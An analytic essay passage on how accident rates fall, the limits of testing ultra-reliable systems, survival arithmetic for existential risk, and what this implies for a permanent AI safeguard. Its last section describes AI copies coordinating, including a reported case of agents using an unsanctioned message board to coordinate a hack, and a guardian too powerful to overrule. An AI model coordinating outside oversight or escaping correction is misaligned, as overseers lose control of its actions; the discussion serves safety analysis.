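With a = 10% and β = 5%, deaths peak when traffic reaches half its final level. The model can therefore explain why road deaths in most rich countries rose until about 1970 and then fell, even if nothing special happened around that year. Koornstra (1992), in *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety*, applied a similar model to Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany, and took the falling risk curve from mathematical learning theory. But Elvik's tests suggest that the underlying trends changed around the turning point, so a single smooth exponential probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

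Oppe's decline depends only on the calendar. In a classic learning curve, it depends on experience. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, describe the original finding from industry, that the logarithm of unit cost falls in a straight line as the logarithm of cumulative output rises. Applied to accidents, this gives a power law,

r = aE^(−b)

where E is accumulated experience, such as all flights so far, and a is now just a constant. Each doubling of experience multiplies the accident rate by 2^(−b). If b = 1, the rate halves.

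Romney Duffey, a nuclear engineer, and his co-author John Saull propose a curve with a floor. They assume that the error rate λ falls in proportion to how far it still is above a minimum λ_m. Duffey (2008), in *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction*, gives the version that he considers the best fit to some 200 years of data:

(λ − λ_m)/(λ₀ − λ_m) = e^(−3N)

Here λ₀ is the starting rate and N is experience as a fraction of the maximum. When N reaches 1, about 5% of the original gap is left. Duffey (2009) estimates the minimum at about one event per 200,000 hours of experience and calls the formula a universal learning curve.

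The good fit is weaker evidence for a floor than it looks, because of how Duffey scales the data. He allows the maximum experience to be the point at which the lowest rate occurred. Any falling series then starts at 1 and ends at 0, and the formula runs from 1 to 0.05. For example, suppose a plain exponential with no floor falls from 100 to 12.5. If 12.5 is treated as its minimum, the rescaled value halfway through is 0.26, and the formula gives 0.22. The two would be indistinguishable in real, noisy data, so a good fit doesn't show that a floor exists.

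The estimated floor is also too high. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts the worldwide aviation accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours, already slightly below Duffey's minimum of five. IATA's figures for 2021–2025 imply at most about one fatal accident per 10 million hours, at least 50 times lower than Duffey's floor. The estimate may be too high partly because Duffey derives one number from very different events, including plane crashes, boiler failures and mistakes in licensing paperwork.

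The curve does not fit every field. Duffey himself reports no significant learning in medical errors or in shipping losses, which he puts at a nearly constant one per 1,000 ship-years in both 1800–1950 and 1972–1997.

### What a learning curve predicts when growth slows

The exponential and the power law look like rivals, but a power law in experience can produce an exponential decline in time. Suppose use grows exponentially, U(t) = U₀e^(gt). Accumulated experience is the sum of all use up to time t:

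E(t) = ∫ U₀e^(gs) ds = (U₀/g)e^(gt), with s running from −∞ to t

So experience grows at the same rate as use. Substituting this into the power law gives

r(t) = a(U₀/g)^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

which is an exponential decline with β = bg. If use grows by 5% a year and b = 1.4, the accident rate falls by 7% a year.

Now suppose growth stops at time 0 and use stays at U₀. Experience then grows in a straight line, E(t) = (U₀/g)(1 + gt), and the accident rate becomes

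r(t) = r(0) × (1 + gt)^(−b)

The yearly improvement is now bg/(1 + gt), so it keeps shrinking. In the example it drops from 7% to 3.5% after 20 years and to about 1.2% after a century. The accident rate takes 13 years to halve the first time, another 21 the second time and about 34 more the third.

Aviation is a good test because the number of flights grew by about 16% a year in 1965–1975 and by less than 4% a year in every decade since. The table compares Barnett's risk per boarding with the cumulative number of jet flights. The flight totals are estimates based on Airbus' figures, assuming steady growth within each decade and allowing for the pandemic. The last column shows the value of b that would make the power law fit.

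| Midpoints compared | Growth in accumulated flights | Fall in death risk | b needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 to 1978–1987 | 3.9 times | 2.1 times | 0.6 |
| 1978–1987 to 1988–1997 | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 0.8 |
| 1988–1997 to 1998–2007 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 1.3 |
| 1998–2007 to 2008–2017 | 1.6 times | 2.9 times | 2.3 |
| 2008–2017 to 2018–2022 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 |

The values in the last column roughly triple, whereas they would be constant if b were. The risk fell 39-fold by 2018–2022, but with the exponent from the first row it would have fallen only about sevenfold. Propeller flights from before the jet age also provided experience. If there were 60 million of them, counting them raises the first exponent to about 1.1, which is still only about half of the last two.

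The power law fits the railway data even less well. British trains ran about 0.45 billion kilometres a year in the late 1960s and only slightly more around 2000. If they had run at the 1960s pace since 1900, the total distance covered would have less than doubled between 1967 and 2019. The accident rate fell by 98% over the same period. To fit a power law, each doubling of distance would have to cut the accident rate by about 99%.

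American coal mining follows the same pattern. The industry accumulated about 36 million miner-years from 1901 to 1970. The next 55 years added only 8 million, a 22% increase, yet the death rate fell by more than 90%.

So accumulated use explains these declines poorly, and the calendar year predicts them better. That makes sense if much of the improvement comes from outside the industry. Computers, materials and weather forecasts improve however many flights there are, and a new law can change every mine at once. A decline of this kind need not slow down when traffic stops growing. But it might slow down if technology stopped improving and the wider economy stopped growing, and we can't test that with records from the last century.

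### What organisations learn from accidents

Some learning comes from accidents themselves. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines, according to his university, BYU.

After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85% for two years. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7% for only a year. A fatal accident at one mine also reduced the risk at every other mine in the country by 2.5–3%. Madsen suggests that the effect fades because people leave, since 37% of the industry's workers change jobs each year.

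The 85% is a rough figure because it is based on few accidents. An average mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, so at that rate the two-year periods after the 938 accidents should contain only seven or eight more in total. The effect also hardly changes the national total, because so few mines have had a recent death.

The small effect on other mines matters more. There were about 39 fatal accidents a year. If each reduced the risk at every other mine by 2.5% for one year, and the effects multiplied, together they would have reduced it by about 60%. With ten accidents a year, the reduction would be only 22%. An industry that learns mainly from its own accidents therefore has less to learn from as it gets safer. This may partly explain the plateau in American coal mining, which has had about ten deaths a year since 2021, although Madsen's data end before the plateau began.

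Forgetting can also produce a plateau. Suppose an industry loses a fraction δ of its useful experience K every year:

dK/dt = U − δK

If use is constant, K stops growing when it reaches U/δ, and an accident rate that depends on K stops falling. The rate would then look exactly as if it had reached a floor, but better training or record-keeping could still lower it.

Haunschild and Sullivan asked which accidents airlines learn from. They used accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997, with an average of 4.1 per 100,000 departures, and scored how varied the causes were. If a share pᵢ of the causes belongs to type i, the score is

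−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The variety of causes scores 0 when there is one cause and 1.39 when there are four equally important ones. An airline whose recent events were one standard deviation more varied in their causes later had 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a reduction of about 40%. Having more recent events also seemed to reduce later ones, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the variety of causes.

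An airline executive interviewed for the study described two accidents at his company. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace engine covers. Investigating the two together showed that staff were rushing to keep flights on time. If both had involved ice, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots. The benefit of varied causes was mainly limited to airlines with few aircraft types. Those with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from other airlines and from new technology. However, the study counts incidents as well as accidents, and incident reports are a doubtful guide to deaths.

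Railroads also learn from each other. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its target, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads.

A serious problem with this kind of research is that the usual regression can show learning where there was none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, then ran that regression, which predicts failure from the number of earlier successes and failures. Each earlier failure appeared to reduce the chance of another by 3 percentage points, a statistically significant but false result.

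The reason is that each stretch of attempts with the same number of earlier failures is a run of successes that ends in a failure. Failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and the regression compensates by treating past failures as protective. In the simulations, significant results appeared nearly half the time instead of 5% of the time. With a better method, Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence of learning in data on liver transplants. The journal gave the paper an award in 2026 for exposing a "fundamental methodological flaw", according to *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*.

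Bennett and Snyder list the airline and railroad studies as using similar methods, but they didn't re-run either. The flaw probably affects the airline study less, because that study counts only the previous three years instead of everything since the start. They don't list Madsen's study, and the flaw wouldn't obviously create an effect that fades within five years. Still, the evidence that organisations learn from accidents is weaker than the number of published studies suggests.

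### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued after Three Mile Island that major accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresees, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He called the resulting accidents "normal accidents" and argued that adding safety devices may make things worse because they add complexity.

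High-reliability theory is the optimistic alternative. Its supporters studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. They credit habits such as reporting small errors, keeping backups, and letting the person who knows most decide. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) tries to combine the theories. He accepts that complex systems will keep having incidents, but argues that an organisation can become highly reliable over time by reporting and studying them.

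Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory are both hard to test. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is compatible with any rate above zero, so even a 39-fold improvement can't refute it. High-reliability theorists chose to study organisations that already had good records, and some of those records may have been due to luck.

In the table at the start of this section, airline deaths have fallen nearly three times as fast as dam failures, even though an airliner is more complex than a dam and gives people less time to react. That doesn't support a stronger version of Perrow's theory, in which complex, tightly coupled technologies improve more slowly, though airlines also replace their aircraft every few decades while old dams stay in service. Rose and Sweeting's finding of little or no learning in nuclear power fits the theory better, but it rests on very few accidents. According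 to Haunschild and Sullivan, Perrow himself later suggested that airlines have relatively few serious accidents partly because information about errors spreads efficiently in that industry. That brings him closer to his opponents, because it means the accident rate depends on how people organise the work as well as on the technology.

### Do very safe systems stop improving?

In 2001, the French safety researcher René Amalberti argued that the safest systems stop improving at about one disaster per one to ten million operations. He thought that more rules, procedures and incident reports might be needed to stay at that level, but that they wouldn't lower the rate much further.

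Worldwide airline figures give this some support. IATA's fatality risk is equivalent to one crash without survivors per 8 million flights, and its five-year average was the same in 2025 as in 2019. But Barnett's two safer groups of countries did better than one disaster per 10 million flights in 2018–2022. Passengers there made about 12 billion boardings, or roughly 110 million flights with 110 passengers each, so that rate would have produced about 11 crashes without survivors. Instead, one crash killed 123 passengers, and MIT News reports that six other accidents killed 30 in total. If the expected number was 11, the chance of two or fewer is about 1 in 800.

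So one in 10 million flights isn't a floor, at least in those countries, and Barnett rejects the idea of an "irreducible risk level" for the same reason. European trains have also gone below one in 10 million, if a typical journey is 100 kilometres. Their rate of 0.85 fatal collisions and derailments per billion train-kilometres is then one per 12 million journeys, and there is no sign that the decline has slowed.

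It is also unclear what counts as an "operation". It could be a flight, an hour of flying or a year of running a reactor, and the same limit is unlikely to apply to all three. The plateaus in the table don't suggest a common limit either. The death rate in American metal and stone mines has levelled off at about two thirds of the rate in coal mines, and British workplaces have a much lower rate than American ones, even allowing for differences in what each country counts. When another industry or country has already done better with similar technology, a plateau is more likely due to institutions than to a physical limit.

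Amalberti's practical warning may still be right. If the methods that lowered the accident rate stop working, further progress will require new ones, and nobody can guarantee that they will be found.

### Why no record can rule out a low floor

A floor above the present rate is easy to rule out. For example, airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 2024 and 2025 combined, which rules out an underlying rate, and therefore a floor, above about 12 a year at present traffic.

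A floor far below the present rate is impossible to exclude. Suppose a curve r(t) that falls all the way to zero fits the record. Now add a small constant rate c, representing accidents that no improvement can prevent. If accidents follow a Poisson process, the probability of the observed record is multiplied by

e^(−cn) × Π[1 + c/r(tᵢ)]

where n is the total exposure and the tᵢ are the times of the accidents. Every term in the product is greater than 1, so adding the floor can't reduce the probability by more than a factor of e^(−cn). Jets have made about a billion flights. With a floor of one disaster per 10 billion flights, cn = 0.1, and the whole history of jet travel becomes at most 10% less probable. No statistical test could reject a floor on that basis.

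More years of data make it easier to tell whether an accident rate has a floor, a level below which it will not fall, but only slowly. In an industry with seven fatal accidents a year, constant traffic and an accident rate that has been falling by 7% a year, a floor at half the present rate should show up clearly in about 15 years. A floor at a tenth of the present rate would take about 40 years to show up, and one at a hundredth would take more than a century. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that analysts know the earlier trend exactly.

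Anyone who wants to certify a new system as extremely safe faces the same difficulty. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a contributor recalls an example from commercial aviation in a 1993 paper they co-wrote on safety-critical software. The limited flying before certification added almost nothing to people's initial confidence in a claim that the accident risk was below one in a billion per hour.

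A plateau doesn't prove that an accident rate is as low as it can go, either. The death rate of American underground coal miners did not fall between 1950 and 1969, but over the next four years the death rate for all coal miners fell by 43%.

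## How far the best achieved rates are from what very long survival requires

If the accident rate never fell below one disaster per 10 billion flights, the remaining risk would make almost no difference to airline passengers. But a risk that small can determine whether a safeguard keeps working for thousands or millions of years, because it adds up every year.

### What a constant hazard allows

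The probability S(t) that a system is still working at time t shrinks in proportion to its hazard rate h(t):

dS/dt = −h(t)S(t)

A new system works with certainty, so S(0) = 1, and the solution is

S(T) = e^(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫ h(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T

H is the cumulative hazard. If the hazard rate h is constant, H is hT, and a 99% chance of lasting until time T requires hT = −ln 0.99, or about 0.01.

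| Time to last | Highest constant yearly hazard for a 99% chance | For a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |

Accepting a 50% chance of survival instead of near-certainty relaxes the requirement by a factor of about 70, which is small compared with the factor of a million between the first row and the last.

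### Observed rates and design targets

Large dams failed at a rate of 7 per 100,000 dam-years in 2001–2018, based on ICOLD's list. Reactors have had about one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years, if we count four accidents. In the two safer groups of countries in Barnett's study, 153 airline passengers, or 1.4 average planeloads, died in about 110 million flights. If an airliner makes 1,500 flights a year, that is about one lost planeload per 50,000 aircraft-years, although one crash caused most of the deaths. The worldwide risk per boarding is nearly six times as high.

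Design targets are much stricter, but they are requirements, not measurements. The best-known target, for civil airliners, allows less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites it along with a target for urban trains that allows a safety-critical processor at most one failure per trillion hours. The highest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, covers targets from one dangerous failure per 100 million hours down to one per billion hours for functions that run continuously.

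The table converts the hourly targets to a year of nonstop running (8,760 hours) and shows the chance of survival if each rate stayed constant. A zero means a chance of less than 1 in 100 million.

| | Yearly rate | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: core melts | 1 in 5,000 | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Observed: large dams | 1 in 14,000 | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Observed: airliners, safer countries | 1 in 50,000 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
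| Target: one failure per billion hours | 1 in 114,000 | 99.1% | 0.02% | 0 |
| Manufacturer's claim: core melt in an AP1000 reactor | 1 in 2 million | 99.95% | 61% | 0 |
| Target: one failure per trillion hours | 1 in 114 million | over 99.99% | 99.1% | 0.02% |

The aviation target is almost exactly the rate required for a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years. For the same chance of lasting a billion years, the observed dam rate is 7 million times too high, and even the train processor's target is about 900 times too high.

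These comparisons are generous. Airlines and utilities maintain their equipment and replace it after a few decades, so nobody has observed what happens to one aircraft or reactor over a thousand years. The aviation target also applies to a single type of failure in a single system. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. They consider that reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems.

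### Why testing can't confirm the targets

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. All Western-built jets together flew 1.26 billion hours between 1959 and 2014.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what an ordinary life test would involve. Engineers run n copies of a system, replace any that fail, and stop after r failures. If the mean time to failure is μ, the expected length of the test is

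D = μr/n

If a system is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, its mean time to failure must be 10 billion hours. Testers would wait on average 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, and Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

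Littlewood and Strigini ask instead what an observer should believe after a test without failures. They describe the observer's initial opinion of the failure rate by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

R(t) = [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]^a

For an observer who starts out with no relevant knowledge, this becomes

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

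A failure-free record of any length therefore gives a 50% chance of going the same length of time again without a failure. For 99% confidence, the record has to be 99 times as long as the period ahead. On this evidence alone, being 99% confident of another thousand years without a failure takes a failure-free record of 99,000 years.

The observer can shorten the test by starting with a more favourable opinion of the system, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, the system is required to have an even chance of lasting a million hours, but engineers can test it for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the engineers would have to believe so almost as firmly before the test as after it.

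Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and in some large programs the next fix eventually becomes as likely to make things worse as better, which is one way a failure rate can reach a lower limit.

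Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six small programs as testers removed bugs. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 after testers removed six bugs. To meet the ten-hour target, it would have to fall below 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

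Other kinds of evidence run into limits too:

- A good development method may have worked every time so far. If n earlier products all met the target, and we knew nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%.
- Separate teams can write several versions of a program and let them vote. But some inputs are hard for everybody, so the versions fail together more often than independent ones would.
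- A mathematical proof can contain a mistake. Even a correct one applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out.

The guidelines for certifying airliner software therefore prescribe good practice and documentation rather than a numerical failure rate. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety systems.

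Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps but warn that the simulation may be unrealistic and the program that checks the answers may be wrong. They stand by their earlier conclusion but deny that it set a universal limit, since what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from one failure in 10 million demands for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor to one in a billion for the EPR proposed in Britain.

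The later article notes that good practice and proofs are evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, not just that its failure rate is below some positive number. If engineers are justifiably 90% confident that a program is perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing because of a fault, however long it runs. No positive constant failure rate can give that. However, "perfect" here means that the program matches its specification, and over a million years the world may stop matching the specification.

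### If the hazard keeps falling

Requirements look very different if the hazard falls. Start with the dam rate, 7 in 100,000 a year, and suppose it drops by 7% every year forever, as fast as airline risk has. The yearly hazards form a geometric series:

H(∞) = 0.00007 × (1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …) = 0.00007/0.07 = 0.001

The chance of never failing is e^(−0.001), or 99.9%. Half of the total danger comes in the first ten years.

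The decline can be slow. If the hazard falls by 2.5% a year, as it historically has for dams, the chance of never failing is 99.7%. A decline of 0.7% a year, which halves the hazard only once a century, is enough for a 99% chance.

Now add a floor c. The hazard is c + (h₀ − c)e^(−βt), and its sum is

H(T) = cT + [(h₀ − c)/β] × (1 − e^(−βT))

The second term can never exceed h₀/β, but the first grows without limit. With a floor of 1 in 10 million a year, the sum is about 0.1 after a million years and 100 after a billion, so the chance of survival is about 90% after a million years and e^(−100), effectively zero, after a billion. Doubling the speed of the decline would take only about 0.0005 off that 100, and even an immediate drop to the floor would barely improve the odds over a billion years. A 99% chance of surviving that long requires a floor of about 1 in 100 billion a year, roughly the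 same rate a constant hazard would need. An engineer watching this system would have trouble noticing the floor in time, because the falling part of the hazard stays larger than the floor for the first 90 years.

A hazard can also fall to zero and still add up to infinity. The power law h₀(1 + t/s)^(−a) does so for some values of a. If a isn't 1, integrating gives

H(T) = [h₀s/(a − 1)] × [1 − (1 + T/s)^(1 − a)]

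When a is greater than 1, the last term vanishes as T grows, and the sum approaches h₀s/(a − 1). When a is less than 1, the sum grows without limit. At a = 1, the hazard falls as 1/t and the sum is h₀s × ln(1 + T/s), which also grows without limit, but extremely slowly. The chance of lasting forever is positive exactly when H(∞) is finite, which for a power law means a > 1.

In this table every hazard starts at 7 in 100,000 a year. All except the constant one initially fall at about 7% a year.

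| Hazard | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 93% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls 7% every year | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Same, with a floor of 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with a floor of 1 in 100 billion | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/√t | 98.9% | 69% | 0.0007% | 0 |

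The 1/t hazard makes failure certain eventually, but the chance of survival doesn't drop to one half for about 10³⁰² years, so for practical purposes it's as good as an endless exponential decline. The 1/√t hazard is much worse. It roughly matches Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system, whose failure rate fell slightly faster than 1/√t as testing time t increased.

The 1/t result depends on the low starting hazard. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior knowledge also has a 1/t hazard. After t₀ years without a failure, this observer puts the chance of surviving another t years at R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t), which corresponds to a hazard of 1/(t₀ + t). If t₀ is 50, the hazard starts at 1 in 50 a year. The system then has about a 5% chance of lasting another thousand years and a 1 in 20 million chance of lasting another billion. This hazard falls because the observer learns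 from survival, even if the system never gets safer.

### Ord, Thorstad and their critics

Philosophers have used the same arithmetic to discuss how long humanity can survive. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *what is existential security*, defines existential risk as risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security", where this risk is low and stays low.

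Ord first supposes that we get the risk of catastrophe down to 1% per century and keep it there. Humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, which he considers a tiny fraction of what it could achieve. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.5%. He therefore describes a risk budget that humanity must spread over its whole future. His starting risk is close to the dam failure rate of 0.7% per century, and his assumed decline is about seventy times slower than the decline in airline risk.

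Ord thinks a continuing decline may be easier than it sounds, because better institutions reduce the risk in many later centuries at once and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. The post adds that the risk needn't fall forever if the future is finite. At a constant 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1%. That is correct, but it replaces the need for an endless decline with the need for an extraordinarily low annual rate.

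David Thorstad is more doubtful. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, responds to a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes a future of a billion years, or 10 million centuries. Thorstad points out that such a reduction implies at least a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long. With a constant risk r per century, this means

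(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

so r can be at most 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6.) Estimates for the present century are often between 15% and 20%, about 100,000 times higher. A reduction that sounds tiny as a share of the total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in every century. Thorstad also doubts that people alive today can do much about the risk a million centuries from now.

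*High risk, low reward* examines how low the later risk must be, and how soon it must fall to that level, for reducing today's risk to have astronomical value. Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and humanity faces a 20% risk per century for N centuries and a much lower constant risk afterwards. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
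|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The chance of surviving 50 dangerous centuries is about 1 in 70,000, so people would be very unlikely to benefit from the safer period that followed. Even the risk in the bottom row, equivalent to 1 in a million a year, is about 70 times lower than the dam failure rate. Thorstad finds no good argument that growing wisdom or political reform would reduce the risk that far. He sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks.

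Economic models offer a possible reason for a lasting decline in risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that technological development can lower risk by speeding up safety technologies and by making society rich enough to pay more for safety. In an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, the best policy can drive the hazard towards zero fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad objects that this version treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the feared risks come from technology itself. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because equipment for deflecting asteroids away from Earth can be used to send one towards it. Governments also may not follow the best policy.

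Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, suggests that a constant extinction risk may be lower than the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Even at 0.01% a year, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is only e^(−100).

The same reply makes a better argument, taken from Nick Beckstead. We know too little about future risks to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. The survival formula supports this. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to an endless 7% decline from the dam rate, and 90% to the same decline stopping at 1 in 10 million a year. The overall chance of lasting a billion years is then about 10%, almost all of it from the first possibility. Thorstad's low figures therefore follow only if we are nearly certain that the risk won't keep falling.

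But the 10% comes entirely from the probability we assigned to the endless decline, and by the same reasoning, high confidence is just as hard to justify. To be 99% confident of lasting a billion years, we would have to be nearly 99% sure that the hazard won't level off at 1 in a billion a year or higher.

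## What the record implies for a permanent AI safeguard

Engineers and regulators have repeatedly reduced the accident rates of dangerous technologies. Airline travel, British trains and American coal mines all became more than 20 times safer over the long run. A permanent AI safeguard, or guardian AI, would be another dangerous technology, so one might expect its hazard rate to fall towards zero too. If the rate fell fast enough, the guardian might never fail.

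Accident rates in these industries did fall, but expecting the same of a permanent AI safeguard assumes that whatever caused the declines would also work on it. The older industries had many similar units, accidents they could survive, outside investigators, the chance to replace bad designs, and growing experience. A single permanent system would have only some of these advantages.

### What a guardian would keep and lose

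Airlines make about 35 million flights a year, so a danger that occurs once in a million flights appears within weeks. A single AI safeguard would add only one system-year of experience each year. After thirty years without a failure, the upper limit on its annual risk of failure would be 1 in 10, by the rule of three.

Developers could imitate an aircraft fleet by running many copies of the safeguard. If 30,000 copies worked for a year on simulated or minor tasks without a serious failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would drop to 1 in 10,000 per copy per year. But that calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real job and that copies fail independently. Copies of one program share its faults, just as every early 737 MAX had the same faulty software.

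AI copies can also act together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of another company. Copies can encounter many different situations in one year, but not the ones that will arise in the year 3000.

Every industry in the record also survived its disasters. After the two MAX crashes, thousands of other airliners kept flying while engineers corrected the fault. The failure of a permanent AI safeguard might leave nobody able to correct it. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.

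Near misses can substitute for accidents as evidence. Nuclear analysts can calculate how close each one came to a core melt because they have a detailed model of the plant. Nobody has a comparable model of an advanced AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that researchers can sometimes tell what one part of a neural network responds to, but this doesn't explain how the whole network makes decisions. So analysts could count an AI's near misses, but they would struggle to say how close each one came to an accident.

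Another option is to make early failures survivable by giving the guardian little power at first and keeping the ability to switch it off. If its hazard fell by 7% a year, nearly 90% of the total danger would fall within a thirty-year probation. But a guardian promoted to its full job would face demands it had never faced before. If its powers kept growing, the same problem would recur with each increase, as it does when a mine keeps raising a tailings dam.

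Outside investigation would be hard to maintain for a permanent AI safeguard. Investigators are useful in aviation because airlines can't refuse them and regulators can ground their aircraft. A system strong enough to protect humanity from every threat may be too strong for anyone to overrule, and its inspectors would then depend on its cooperation.

If "permanent" describes the job and not the machine, people could still replace the guardian's design, but each replacement or update adds risk. Yampolskiy, quoted in the online post *Designing for perpetual control*, says the system would have to guarantee that each new iteration is as safe as the last. A 99% chance of getting through a thousand years requires the risk per update to be below about 1 in 100,000 with yearly updates, or about 1 in 36 million with daily ones. Never updating the guardian avoids this risk but leaves its known faults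 in place. Taking it out of service for repairs means people have to manage without it in the meantime, as they did when train protection failed at Urda.

That leaves experience, which a guardian would certainly accumulate. But accumulated use explains the past declines poorly, and much of the improvement seems to have come from outside the industries. A guardian could benefit from such progress too, but so could anyone who wanted to attack it. Aircraft face less of this problem, since mountains and thunderstorms don't become more dangerous as technology improves.

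The record therefore gives some reason to expect that AI systems will become safer if people can watch them, switch them off and replace them, but much less reason to expect this of a single system that nobody can overrule, which is the case the argument is about.

### Storing goals for a billion years

Another case for optimism rests on what future AI could do rather than on accident records. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as people, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years.

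The argument has three steps. The institution could store its values, or entire minds, as digital data and correct any errors. AI systems could do all its work, so it wouldn't depend on people whose goals differ from its own. And if it had uncontested military and economic power, it could stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. The main exceptions are alien civilisations and the eventual end of usable resources.

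The discussion of the article includes a calculation for the first step. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, a single bit then has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. Now store every bit five times, and once a day reset all five to the majority value. An error gets through only if at least three of the five flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

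10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

At that rate, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) has at least a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

This assumes that the flips are independent, which the failures of the backup generators at Fukushima were not. If some shared cause destroyed all the copies once in a billion years on average, the chance of survival would be 37%. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could do this, and they rely on the institution's dominance to prevent it.

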